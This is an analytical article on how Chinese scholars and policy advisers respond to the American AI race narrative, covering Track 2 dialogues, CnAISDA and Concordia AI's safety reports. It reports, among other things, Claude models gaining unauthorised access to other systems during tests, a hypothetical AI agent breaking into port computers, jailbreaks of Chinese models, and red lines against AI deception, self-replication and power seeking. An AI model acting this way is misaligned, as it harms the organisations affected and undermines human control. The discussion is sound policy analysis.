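# Chinese scholars and policy advisers on US–China AI competition and the race narrative

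## The American race narrative and the Chinese advisers who answer it

The race narrative describes artificial intelligence (AI) development as a contest between the United States and China that one side wins and the other loses. American officials, executives and commentators have used it since 2017 to argue for export controls, military spending and lighter regulation. A small circle of Chinese scholars, former officials and policy researchers has answered them, often in English. They usually reply that the two countries compete but also face common dangers from AI, and that a zero-sum view, in which every Chinese gain is an equal American loss, makes those dangers harder to manage. Several of these writers advise the Chinese government, but there is little evidence of how much it listens to them.

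### What the race narrative holds

The American race argument holds that leadership in AI brings lasting economic and military power, that China intends to lead, and that the United States must therefore stay ahead. On this view, anything that slows American developers helps China. The fullest official version is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 with "Winning the Race" on its title page. The White House wrote that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, compared the contest to the space race, and predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

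The plan's introduction mentions only "competitors", but later sections name China in proposals to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Most of the plan concerns domestic measures, such as removing regulation and building data centres and power supply faster. Michael Kratsios, one of its three signatories, later told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reported his remarks.

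Advocates of the race disagree about what winning means. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, senior figures in the Biden administration came to see it as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. They feared that the first country to reach it would gain an advantage no rival could undo. On that view, it makes sense to deny China advanced chips. David Sacks, who was Donald Trump's White House adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and on his view it can make sense to sell China the chips. Allies may dislike both definitions. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the Washington think tank's commentary on the plan, Vivek Chilukuri pointed out that open talk of "dominance" is hard to reconcile with asking other countries to build on American systems.

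### From China's 2017 plan to "whoever wins AI wins"

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, released in July 2017 by China's cabinet, the State Council, set off American alarm. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and sets three targets. China was to catch up with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. None of the targets mentions the United States. The State Council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and it asked for AI that was "safe, reliable, and controllable".

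Washington focused on China's ambition. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, paraphrased China's position as "We're going to do whatever it takes to surpass the United States", which is blunter than anything in the three targets. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a paper that objected to the zero-sum framing early on, quotes her and the head of a technology trade group, who described a new "hysteria" in the capital about losing the lead in innovation.

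Companies soon began to use the idea. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would make American firms "fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

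A commercial motive does not make an argument false, and Transformer grants that some advocates are sincere. Its more serious objection is to the premise about China. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main blueprint for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power to build it. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 includes a cautious line about exploring paths to it. Overall, this is decent evidence against a state-run Chinese sprint to AGI. It does not refute the simpler claim that China wants to lead in AI, a goal the State Council put in writing in 2017.

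By 2026 advocates were using the narrative mainly against regulation. In *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, Moriarty (2026) reported in June that Sacks, who had left the White House, put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that too many rules could lose it. Babin (2026), a congressman, made a similar case a month later in *Trump sees the China threat*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. In *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Superville and Tang (2026) reported Trump's response the next day: the United States was ahead of China, and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Trump had dinner with Amodei two weeks later but still thought strict regulation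 could let China overtake, Kitson (2026) reported in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*.

Amodei is an awkward opponent for the president because he also wants to stay ahead of China. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that a group of allied countries scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. So people who believe in the rivalry can still disagree about whether to slow down.

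The narrative also reaches readers in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the White House published its plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's comment, reported secondhand in Transformer, but it explains why some Chinese advisers have answered the narrative.

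### The Chinese writers and their distance from the state

Fu Ying has the longest official career among them. She joined the foreign ministry in 1978, served as ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and Britain, and was vice minister from 2009 to 2013. She then chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and was the Congress's spokesperson until 2018, according to *FU Ying*, her official biography from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She is the center's founding chair.

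Xue Lan is a scholar of public policy, but his current posts connect him to policymaking more directly than hers do. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026) lists him as director of the national expert committee on AI governance, and the University of Hong Kong lists him as a Counsellor of the State Council. In May 2026 he took part in a discussion on Capitol Hill, which Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* describes.

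Two younger scholars, Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, come from the same university. Xiao is deputy director of CISS and vice-dean of I-AIIG. Sun heads the US-Europe programme at CISS, according to the Carter Center's *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*. Because Xiao holds senior posts at both institutes, agreement between them should not count as independent confirmation.

Concordia AI is the furthest from the government. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, describes it as a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. English-speaking readers know it mostly for its reports on AI safety in China.

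### Dialogue tracks and the word anquan

These writers also take part in talks with Americans, which diplomats sort into tracks. Track 1 is between governments, Track 1.5 mixes officials with outside experts, and Track 2 has only unofficial experts. CISS uses the label Track 2 for the dialogue on AI and international security that it has held with Brookings since 2019, though a participant who is a former vice minister is not entirely unofficial. People in such a meeting can try out ideas without committing their governments, but nothing they agree on is binding.

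The Chinese word *anquan* is hard to translate because it covers both AI safety (preventing harm caused by AI systems) and AI security (protecting those systems from attack). Concordia AI's newsletter often translates it as "safety/security". Other translators pick one, and sometimes switch partway through a text. In the English version of a document that Chinese experts circulated in Paris in 2025, governments are asked to improve "AI safety" and, in the same paragraph, to build "AI security research networks". The Chinese version uses *anquan* both times.

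Officials use the word even more broadly. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to carry out *anquan* assessments, which deal mostly with politically sensitive content. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of an *anquan* supervision system for AI, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. So "AI safety" in an English translation does not necessarily refer to loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

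### What the texts can be evidence of

None of this writing is government policy, which Beijing states in its own documents, such as the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Much of it is aimed at foreigners. An author who addresses Americans may be sincere and still hope to soften American policy, so an argument carries more weight when it is also made to a Chinese audience. Some of these arguments have reached Chinese audiences. *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, which Xiao wrote for the *South China Morning Post*, also appeared in a Chinese version on CISS's WeChat account. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that advanced AI would eliminate humanity "if we don't do anything".

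Authors in China also face limits on what they can publish. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that the Party strictly manages the information environment and that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. If these writers rarely attack Beijing's AI policy, we can infer little from that about what they think of it.

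Fu Ying's remarks in Paris in February 2025 mix official positions with personal views. In CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she blames Washington for blocking Chinese technology and asks each side to respect the other's "core interests", which any Chinese diplomat might have said. She also recalls warning that if countries use advanced AI against each other, the machines are more likely to win. The warning is better evidence of her own views, because China's leaders were then concerned above all with AI as a source of growth.

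These authors are still worth reading as more than private individuals because, as Singer and colleagues note, academics are often the main channels for policy ideas in China, and many advise senior Party leaders. Their texts show which arguments well-connected people think are worth making and which ones the authorities allow. Determining whether those arguments change policy requires other evidence.

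### CnAISDA as a test of influence

The best-documented case is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders present as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues' Carnegie study draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They trace the idea to November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced their own institutes at the Bletchley Park summit, which China also attended. Chinese experts who were already in touch with foreign colleagues wanted a similar institute. Through 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing for the role, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute.

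The association finally appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. The study names Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as notable figures in building it. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Fu said in Paris that a network lets everyone take part. Singer and colleagues add that this structure spared the government from picking a winner.

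She also said that China had set up CnAISDA "with government support". Singer and colleagues found the claim credible but could not establish what the support was. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has since publicly confirmed government backing. CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. Britain's institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not test AI models itself, although some of its members do. Its name also changes with the audience, putting "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

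Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's founders may have influenced the leadership. Their main evidence is a Politburo study session in April 2025, two months after the association's launch. The session's official summary included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and proposals for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems. But the Party had already set its goal of an AI supervision system in July 2024, before the association existed. The founders could have influenced both the goal and the study session, or the leadership could have reached its view without them and found them useful for dealing with foreigners. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions.

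They proposed the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early check, and reported modest results that October in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Chinese companies renewed a set of voluntary safety commitments under the association's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks (those of the most capable AI models), but DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was missing. None of the Chinese signatories of a similar international pledge, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, had fulfilled it. CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget. Premier Li Qiang used the conference to promote a new international organisation for AI cooperation, and Chinese diplomacy increasingly put spreading AI abroad ahead of frontier safety. American policy was also an obstacle. In March 2025 the US government had put the Beijing Academy, one of the association's main members, on a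 trade blacklist, which makes even permitted contact with it riskier for Americans.

MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, is more hopeful. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists the association and its leaders' warnings among the encouraging signs. But Yao and Xue were giving such warnings before CnAISDA existed, so the warnings are better evidence of their own beliefs than of what the state will do. Elmgren, Singer and Guest would see a role for the association inside China, such as testing the country's most advanced models, as stronger evidence of the leadership's concern.

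## 2019 to 2024: talks on military AI and the first reports on AI safety in China

Fu Ying argued against an AI race more than five years before CnAISDA launched in Paris. At a forum in Beijing in November 2019, she asked whether China and the United States would face the technology "together or as enemies". In the edited text of the speech, CISS's *Why The US Should Join China in Future-Proofing AI Technology* (2020), she recalled that Washington and Moscow went through crises that threatened mankind before they settled on restraint and coexistence, and she wondered whether it would take a bigger crisis this time.

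Her case was mostly practical, and it implied that zero-sum thinking is a mistake even for a country that cares only about its own interests. AI researchers build on each other's work across borders, so neither country could monopolise progress. American companies led in semiconductors and American universities led in research, but China had the largest market of users, which helps developers improve their algorithms faster. If Washington forced the two countries apart, she said, China would find other partners or build its own technology, and American companies would lose influence.

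Fu also said that American alarm came partly from a misreading of the 2017 plan. She said China hoped to become "one of the world's innovation centres, not the only centre". The Chinese text allows this reading because its adjective, *zhuyao*, can mean "main" or "major", and DigiChina's translators chose "primary". Her broader claim, that China does not share the American view of high technology as an area of strategic rivalry, is much weaker. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition in the same plan. According to the China Media Project, a research group critical of Beijing's AI policy, Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that AI was a "strategic lever" for competing in the global technology race.

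### The Fu–Allen essays

A month before the speech, Fu had begun unofficial talks with American security experts about AI in weapons. She led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side. The teams held one-day meetings in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online in October 2020. Fu and Allen (2020) then made the talks public in a pair of essays, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. Gardels, who edits *Noema*, introduced the essays to the magazine's readers in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* and called the approach "a partnership of rivals".

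Allen listed four topics:

- Off-limits targets: whether AI-enabled weapons need new limits on what they may attack, and whether some places should be "AI-free zones".
- Proportionality and human oversight: how to keep a response in proportion, and people involved, so that a clash does not escalate by accident.
- Off-limits data: what data militaries may use to train these systems, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's data. Corrupted data could lead a system to treat civilian targets as military ones.
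- Norms: what part the two countries should play in writing international rules.

Fu's essay concentrates on three technical dangers. The first is that an attacker may be unable to limit a strike. A lawful weapon has to distinguish civilian from military targets and avoid excessive collateral damage, and she doubted that existing AI could guarantee either. The second is unreliable data. Biased data can produce bad recommendations, and if another country contaminates the data, commanders may deploy forces based on false reconnaissance. The third, which she called the "ultimate challenge", is cooperation between people and machines. AI systems lack human intuition and responsibility, and their reasoning is hard to interpret. She thought these weaknesses could magnify a battlefield clash into an international crisis.

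Even so, she did not support a ban on weapons that find and kill people on their own. She argued that countries would not agree on one soon, and that in the meantime "militarization is all but inevitable". She preferred to hold AI-enabled weapons to existing international law, including the UN Charter's limits on the use of force. Her argument is realistic about diplomacy, and also convenient for any state developing such weapons. It is hard to reconcile with the first danger she described. If AI cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers, existing law already prohibits many autonomous attacks, and the main difficulty is getting militaries to admit this.

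The Chinese team's most concrete proposal was a five-level scale of weapon autonomy: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The level names resemble those engineers use for self-driving cars. Fu hoped the scale would help countries define the role of human commanders, but in her essay she does not define the boundaries between the levels or specify at which level a person must approve an attack.

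Both teams affirmed that the use of AI-enabled weapons should follow international law, and that the weapons' developers and operators should be trained and held responsible for that. They also affirmed that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the two sides should keep talking. Allen stressed that these were the experts' views and not necessarily their governments'. The point about human oversight is the most important, but the word "appropriate" leaves open the question that the scale was meant to answer.

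The essays differ most in how they explain the rivalry. Fu listed Chinese diplomatic initiatives, said China was ready to cooperate, and concluded that technological breakthroughs "should not be pushed into a zero-sum situation". Allen described a security dilemma, in which each country speeds up its weapons programme in response to the other's. He thought talk of an arms race would add to the strain, but that "a runaway arms race is not inevitable". The accounts are compatible, since both sides can lose in a security dilemma, but Allen's explains why declarations of goodwill are not enough, because a worried rival needs to see some restraint. He therefore wanted norms and confidence-building measures quickly, before militaries had built AI into their plans and become unwilling to give it up.

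### From weapons to loss of control

The dialogue continued with about two rounds a year. CISS (2026) reported that the fourteenth took place in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, with more than 40 participants. By then the agenda had moved well beyond battlefield uses of AI, and participants discussed the misuse of AI by non-state actors, its effects on nuclear and biological security, and ways to align AI systems with human intentions so that people do not lose control of them.

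They also discussed what "loss of control" means. The two teams have drawn up glossaries of AI terms, which is useful because one side's word for safety also covers security. An agreement on "loss of control" would achieve little if the Americans meant a system that resists shutdown and the Chinese meant any serious malfunction.

The results of the talks are harder to judge. In 2026 CISS published an essay defending such exchanges on the ground that they "help reduce misunderstanding". That is plausible, but CISS hosts the talks, and outsiders cannot check the claim while the discussions stay private. The institute's summary of the Munich round lists topics but no disagreements. The talks have, however, continued through a pandemic, the chip controls and two changes of American president.

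### Concordia AI's first two reports

Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* reports cover non-military frontier AI. The organisation published the first on 23 October 2023, according to its *AI Safety in China #4*. Shortly afterwards, its chief executive, Brian Tse, gave the report to other guests at the Bletchley Park summit. Few foreigners then knew what Chinese scientists thought about the dangers of advanced AI, which made it easy to claim, as part of the race narrative, that they did not care.

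According to the first report's executive summary, reproduced in the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, at least thirteen Chinese laboratories had published safety research in the previous year, and frontier risks had become a common topic at China's main AI conferences. The government had strong tools, such as a register of algorithms and compulsory safety reviews, but was not using them against frontier risks. Developers mostly tested their models for truthfulness and toxic content, and hardly at all for dangerous capabilities.

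Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) published an update, *The State of AI Safety in China*, the following May. They collected papers from April 2023 onwards that had substantial Chinese authorship and were about large models or AI for scientific research, and sorted them by subject, such as alignment or robustness (how well a model withstands attack). To find the main research groups, they looked at the last two or three names on each paper, where senior researchers usually appear, and counted any group with a researcher in one of those positions on at least three papers. The report left out autonomous weapons and several AI security topics, such as the cyber defence of models and the physical security of AI facilities.

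Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month in the seven months before. Alignment was the most popular subject, while few people were studying how frontier models work internally. Eleven groups qualified as important, most of them at universities. The first report had listed thirteen, but Zhou and colleagues had since made the criteria for inclusion stricter.

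The increase is real, but the count includes work on watermarking and on attacks that trick chatbots, so many of the papers have little to do with human extinction. It also doesn't show whether safety research was growing faster than Chinese AI research as a whole. As a sign of quality, Zhou and colleagues note that eight of the eleven groups had a senior safety researcher who had won or been nominated for a major conference award, or who ranked among the most cited 2 per cent in the field. They concede that such measures are incomplete and lag behind events.

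They found less change in government and industry. Beijing had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in six months. A national standard from February 2024 named deception and self-replication as long-term risks but contained no concrete measures against them. Three developers, including DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, had described safety work on their new models, but none had tested for the more extreme risks.

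Diplomacy had a similar gap. Of the eight Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on AI that China and Western countries had held since 2022, only two focused on frontier safety. Most participants were foreign policy and military experts. Few scientists, companies or specialists in biological or cyber security took part, although an agreement on frontier AI would depend on their knowledge.

### The red lines and the minister

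One of the two exceptions was the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and two colleagues convened its first meetings, in October 2023 and March 2024. At the second, in Beijing, Fu Ying and Xue Lan were among those who signed a statement with five red lines, which Zhou and colleagues summarise as:

- autonomous replication or improvement;
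- power seeking;
- assisting weapon development;
- cyberattacks;
- deception.

The signatories also recommended that governments register models above a certain level of capability. Both IDAIS statements asked governments and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance.

The red lines were a big step beyond the Fu–Allen essays of 2020, which dealt with the risk that commanders would misuse AI or trust it too much. Three of the five red lines concern what an AI system might do against its makers' wishes, and the list is specific enough for developers to test models against it. But signing required little of the signatories. Zhipu's chief executive signed, while his company's published safety work dealt mainly with harmful and toxic content.

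Some Chinese leaders were using similar language. At Davos in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang spoke of red lines that AI must not cross. This was two months before the Beijing meeting, so he could not have taken the phrase from its statement. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed Xi on AI in 2018, warned of the "extinction of humanity" in newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department. His warning is better evidence that these fears had entered domestic debate than an English-language essay would be.

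Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology, called AI "the new focus of global great power competition" in a magazine that China's internet regulator oversees, and wrote that "development is the greatest security". He also supported AI ethics and international cooperation. Zhou and colleagues treat the essay as a sign of official ambivalence, and see Beijing as promoting development and safety at once. That reading is fair, but an American who believes in the race could also quote Yin accurately to support that belief. Yin's essay contradicts Fu's 2019 claim that China does not see technology this way.

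### What the later editions changed

Later editions pay more attention to what companies disclose. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports Concordia's finding, probably from its 2025 edition, that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that the figure was five of ten leading developers in the 2026 edition, published in July. The sample had changed, so the two figures do not prove an improvement.

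The five-of-ten figure is also based on a lenient standard, which counts a developer if it reported results alongside any release in the past year. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 (3.6 per cent), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results published at or before launch. The review covers years when hardly anyone was testing for frontier risks, and companies may test privately. Still, both studies suggest that companies usually don't publish safety results.

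The 2026 edition also describes a change in Chinese regulators' concerns. Their earlier rules dealt mainly with the content AI systems produce, Thorbecke writes, but the spread of AI agents has turned their attention to the actions these systems can take. Concordia counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). If its definitions have stayed roughly the same, monthly output has nearly quadrupled since the 2024 edition. Concordia also counted 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, so the growth is weak evidence about safety work inside companies.

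Concordia now also runs its own tests. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced that Concordia's monitoring platform showed safeguards against misuse improving but no change in safety against loss of control. In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold.

### How far to trust the reports

The 2024 report attributes the red lines to a "small but influential group" of Chinese experts, which leaves open how many other people agree with them. The best new poll that Zhou and colleagues could find came from a state-backed news site, where 63 per cent of respondents agreed that AI development might lead to loss of control. However, more than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and nobody had defined "loss of control".

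Later reporting suggests that the group is still a minority. AI doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many people in China, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) notes that when American AI executives proposed a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering". The ministry may have been reacting more to the Americans' motives than to the risk. Even so, its reply was very different from the statement that Fu and Xue had signed.

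Concordia is also part of the field it describes. In the 2024 report, it discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and says that none of this work was related to the report. It had a less obvious conflict as deputy chief expert of the committee that Zhou and colleagues rank as the most active on frontier safety in China's AI Industry Alliance. According to AI Frontiers, Concordia worked with Shanghai AI Lab in 2025 on the lab's strategy for reducing frontier risks. A year later, Concordia counted the lab as co-author of roughly a tenth of China's frontier safety papers. Concordia's chief executive, Tse, also campaigns, and in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* attacks the argument that America must race because China ignores safety.

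The sharpest criticism has come from Alex Colville of the China Media Project, who in July 2025 disputed the growing belief that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were converging. The China Media Project reported that a Chinese standard from that year requires developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Later in 2025, Colville named Concordia among the groups that amplify China's promises on regulation. He had needed about five minutes to get weapon and drug recipes from DeepSeek and Alibaba models, using a trick that no longer worked on ChatGPT. The China Media Project told readers to expect China to put its own interests before safety.

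Colville's tests were informal, but they fit Concordia's own findings. Concordia had already said in its 2024 report that Chinese standards dealt mainly with content and that developers had done little about frontier risks, so the charge that it amplifies promises is only partly fair. Colville and Concordia disagree mainly about how much hope to place in the scientists. Colville accepts that some are sincere, but doubts that they can push against the government's priorities.

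### The official steps of 2024

In November 2023 Xi and Joe Biden agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. Concordia AI thought it might cover the risks of advanced systems, according to *AI Safety in China #5*. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the day Concordia published its second report, but no regular meetings followed. According to Thorbecke, official contact on AI safety then stopped for two years.

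The only joint result came in November 2024, when the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, calls this their first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, which implies that the Geneva talks had not produced one. He admits that it may sound easy to agree on.

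The statement applies the principle of human control, which Fu's and Allen's teams had affirmed four years earlier, to nuclear weapons. Officials may have reached the same position independently, since neither government had an obvious reason to want a machine deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. The presidents also chose the narrowest and least disputed case. Their statement does not cover the conventional weapons that the two teams had focused on, or any of the five red lines.

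## 2025 and 2026: Chinese arguments against the race narrative, and Chinese views that accept rivalry

Three months after the two presidents' statement on nuclear weapons, Fu Ying argued that bad relations between their countries had themselves become an AI safety problem. Other Chinese scholars have since criticized the race narrative on different grounds, and a few have accepted much of it.

### Fu Ying's third level of concern

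Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, wrote that Chinese safety concerns had mostly been about AI already in use, in fields such as finance and healthcare, and about the risks of future systems. She added geopolitical interference as a third level. She described technological innovation as a steeply rising curve and China–US relations as a falling line, with the two crossing at a point that "should never have happened". Her point is that the need to cooperate is growing while the ability to do so shrinks, though the crossing itself has no meaning because the two lines measure different things.

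The warning Fu recalled in Paris came from a 2019 discussion in Beijing, where Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, asked her how the Chinese saw AI safety. She told him that the machines would probably win if countries turned AI on each other, but that people should be able to keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together with the rest of humanity. She did not explain how the machines would win. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe one way this could happen: rivals trying to finish first cut back on safety work and regulation, and end up building something they cannot control.

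Fu also claimed that American companies lead in the "virtual world" of frontier models and China in the "real world" of applications, and that combining the two would be the best path to safe AI. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, partly supports her claim about applications. It describes Chinese companies moving quickly into robotaxis, delivery drones and phones that can operate apps for their owners, but still counts the American companies Waymo and Tesla as global leaders in self-driving. Her claim about frontier models has held up less well. In August 2026 Xiao Qian pointed to Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot, as a sign that China was no longer merely catching up. As the two countries' strengths become more alike, they have less to gain from combining them.

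Fu blames the interference on Washington alone, but Chan notes that Beijing has also limited imports of Nvidia's advanced chips to protect its own chip industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Beijing has told Chinese AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

### Xiao Qian's three objections

Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* (May 2026) is the most systematic criticism of the race narrative. She argues that the narrative hides how interconnected AI development is, rewards speed over safety, and creates mistrust.

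She is right about the history of interconnection. Developers in both countries share supply chains, researchers and open-source code. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models relied on H800 chips, which the American company Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). US companies use Chinese technology too. Airbnb's chief executive has said that its customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model.

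But countries can depend on each other and still be rivals. American chip controls hurt China because it needs the chips. Both governments are trying to reduce their dependence on each other. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* explains that Beijing's five-year plan of March 2026 calls for "extraordinary measures" to rely less on foreign technology. If Beijing succeeds, Xiao's objection will become less true.

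The complaint about speed is easy to document. When politicians treat AI as a contest, she writes, developers disclose less, and sharing information about risks becomes politically sensitive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that OpenAI has used the race to argue against copyright rules.

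Rivalry with China may not cause most of the hurry. American AI companies also race one another, and Chinese companies neglect safety even though the race narrative is much weaker in China. For example, Remler (2026) reports in *Red Lines*, a report for CNAS, that the share of harmful biology questions Tencent's Hunyuan models refused on one test fell from 98 per cent to 6 per cent in later releases. Commercial competition may be enough to cause such carelessness.

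Xiao worries most about mistrust. If each side assumes that the other's gain is its own loss, even a precaution can look like a hostile move. Xiao (2026) had written in March, in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, that officials first ask of any joint project whether it would help the other side. She was also unusually frank about her own country, writing that Chinese diplomats more often see trust as a precondition for cooperation, while Western governments tend to think that rules and transparency can build it. A government that requires trust first will find it hardest to cooperate when it most needs to. Xiao thinks the dangers of AI justify limited cooperation without trust.

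But some of the mistrust has causes other than the race narrative. Remler cites Anthropic's account of a group, probably Chinese, that used the company's AI to run an almost fully automated hacking campaign. American officials would worry about that even without the narrative.

### A fault that looks like an attack

Xiao's argument about mistrust leads to her most original point, which is that AI makes accidents harder to tell from attacks. "What is, in fact, a failure may be perceived as intent", she writes. She describes the danger in general terms, but an invented case shows how it could unfold:

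1. A Chinese company uses an AI agent to look for weaknesses in its own network. Through an error, the agent gets into outside systems and disables computers at an American port.
2. American officials can see that the software came from China, but not whether anyone ordered it to act. Relations are bad, so they assume that someone did.
3. The damage is spreading at machine speed. Waiting for a full investigation could mean losing more ports, so they order a counterattack on Chinese networks.
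4. Chinese leaders know of no attack by their side. They see an unprovoked American one, and have just as little time to decide what to do.

Nobody in this scenario wants a conflict, and its first step is realistic. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reported that on 9 September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Dong Ting, Xiao's colleague at CISS, describes a similar problem with fake videos. Within hours, people can take an unverified clip for an operation by the other government, long before experts have finished examining it.

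The counterattack is the most doubtful step, because officials could disconnect the affected computers and wait, and governments have good reason to check before they strike a nuclear power. Xiao does not mention that if accidents can look like attacks, a government that has attacked can call it an accident. An assurance from Beijing would therefore calm Washington only if the Americans had some way to check it. Xiao's case is a good argument for contact between the two governments but a weaker one against the race narrative, because any two hostile states with fast, unreliable AI would face the same danger.

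### Lu Chuanying's two paths to AGI

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, doubts that the United States and China are taking the same path to AGI. His essay appeared in June 2026 in a CISS collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026).

He calls the American path "model-centric". A few large companies concentrate computing power and money on ever more capable models, and the government supports them with research funding, infrastructure and export controls. This favours quick breakthroughs, but the country may get stuck with a technical approach that stops working. China follows what he calls a "general-purpose infrastructure path". The state coordinates computing networks, data and opportunities to use AI, so that AI's abilities spread through the economy. He thinks this path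 is more stable but harder to coordinate, and that nobody can predict when it will produce a breakthrough. He declines to say which path is better.

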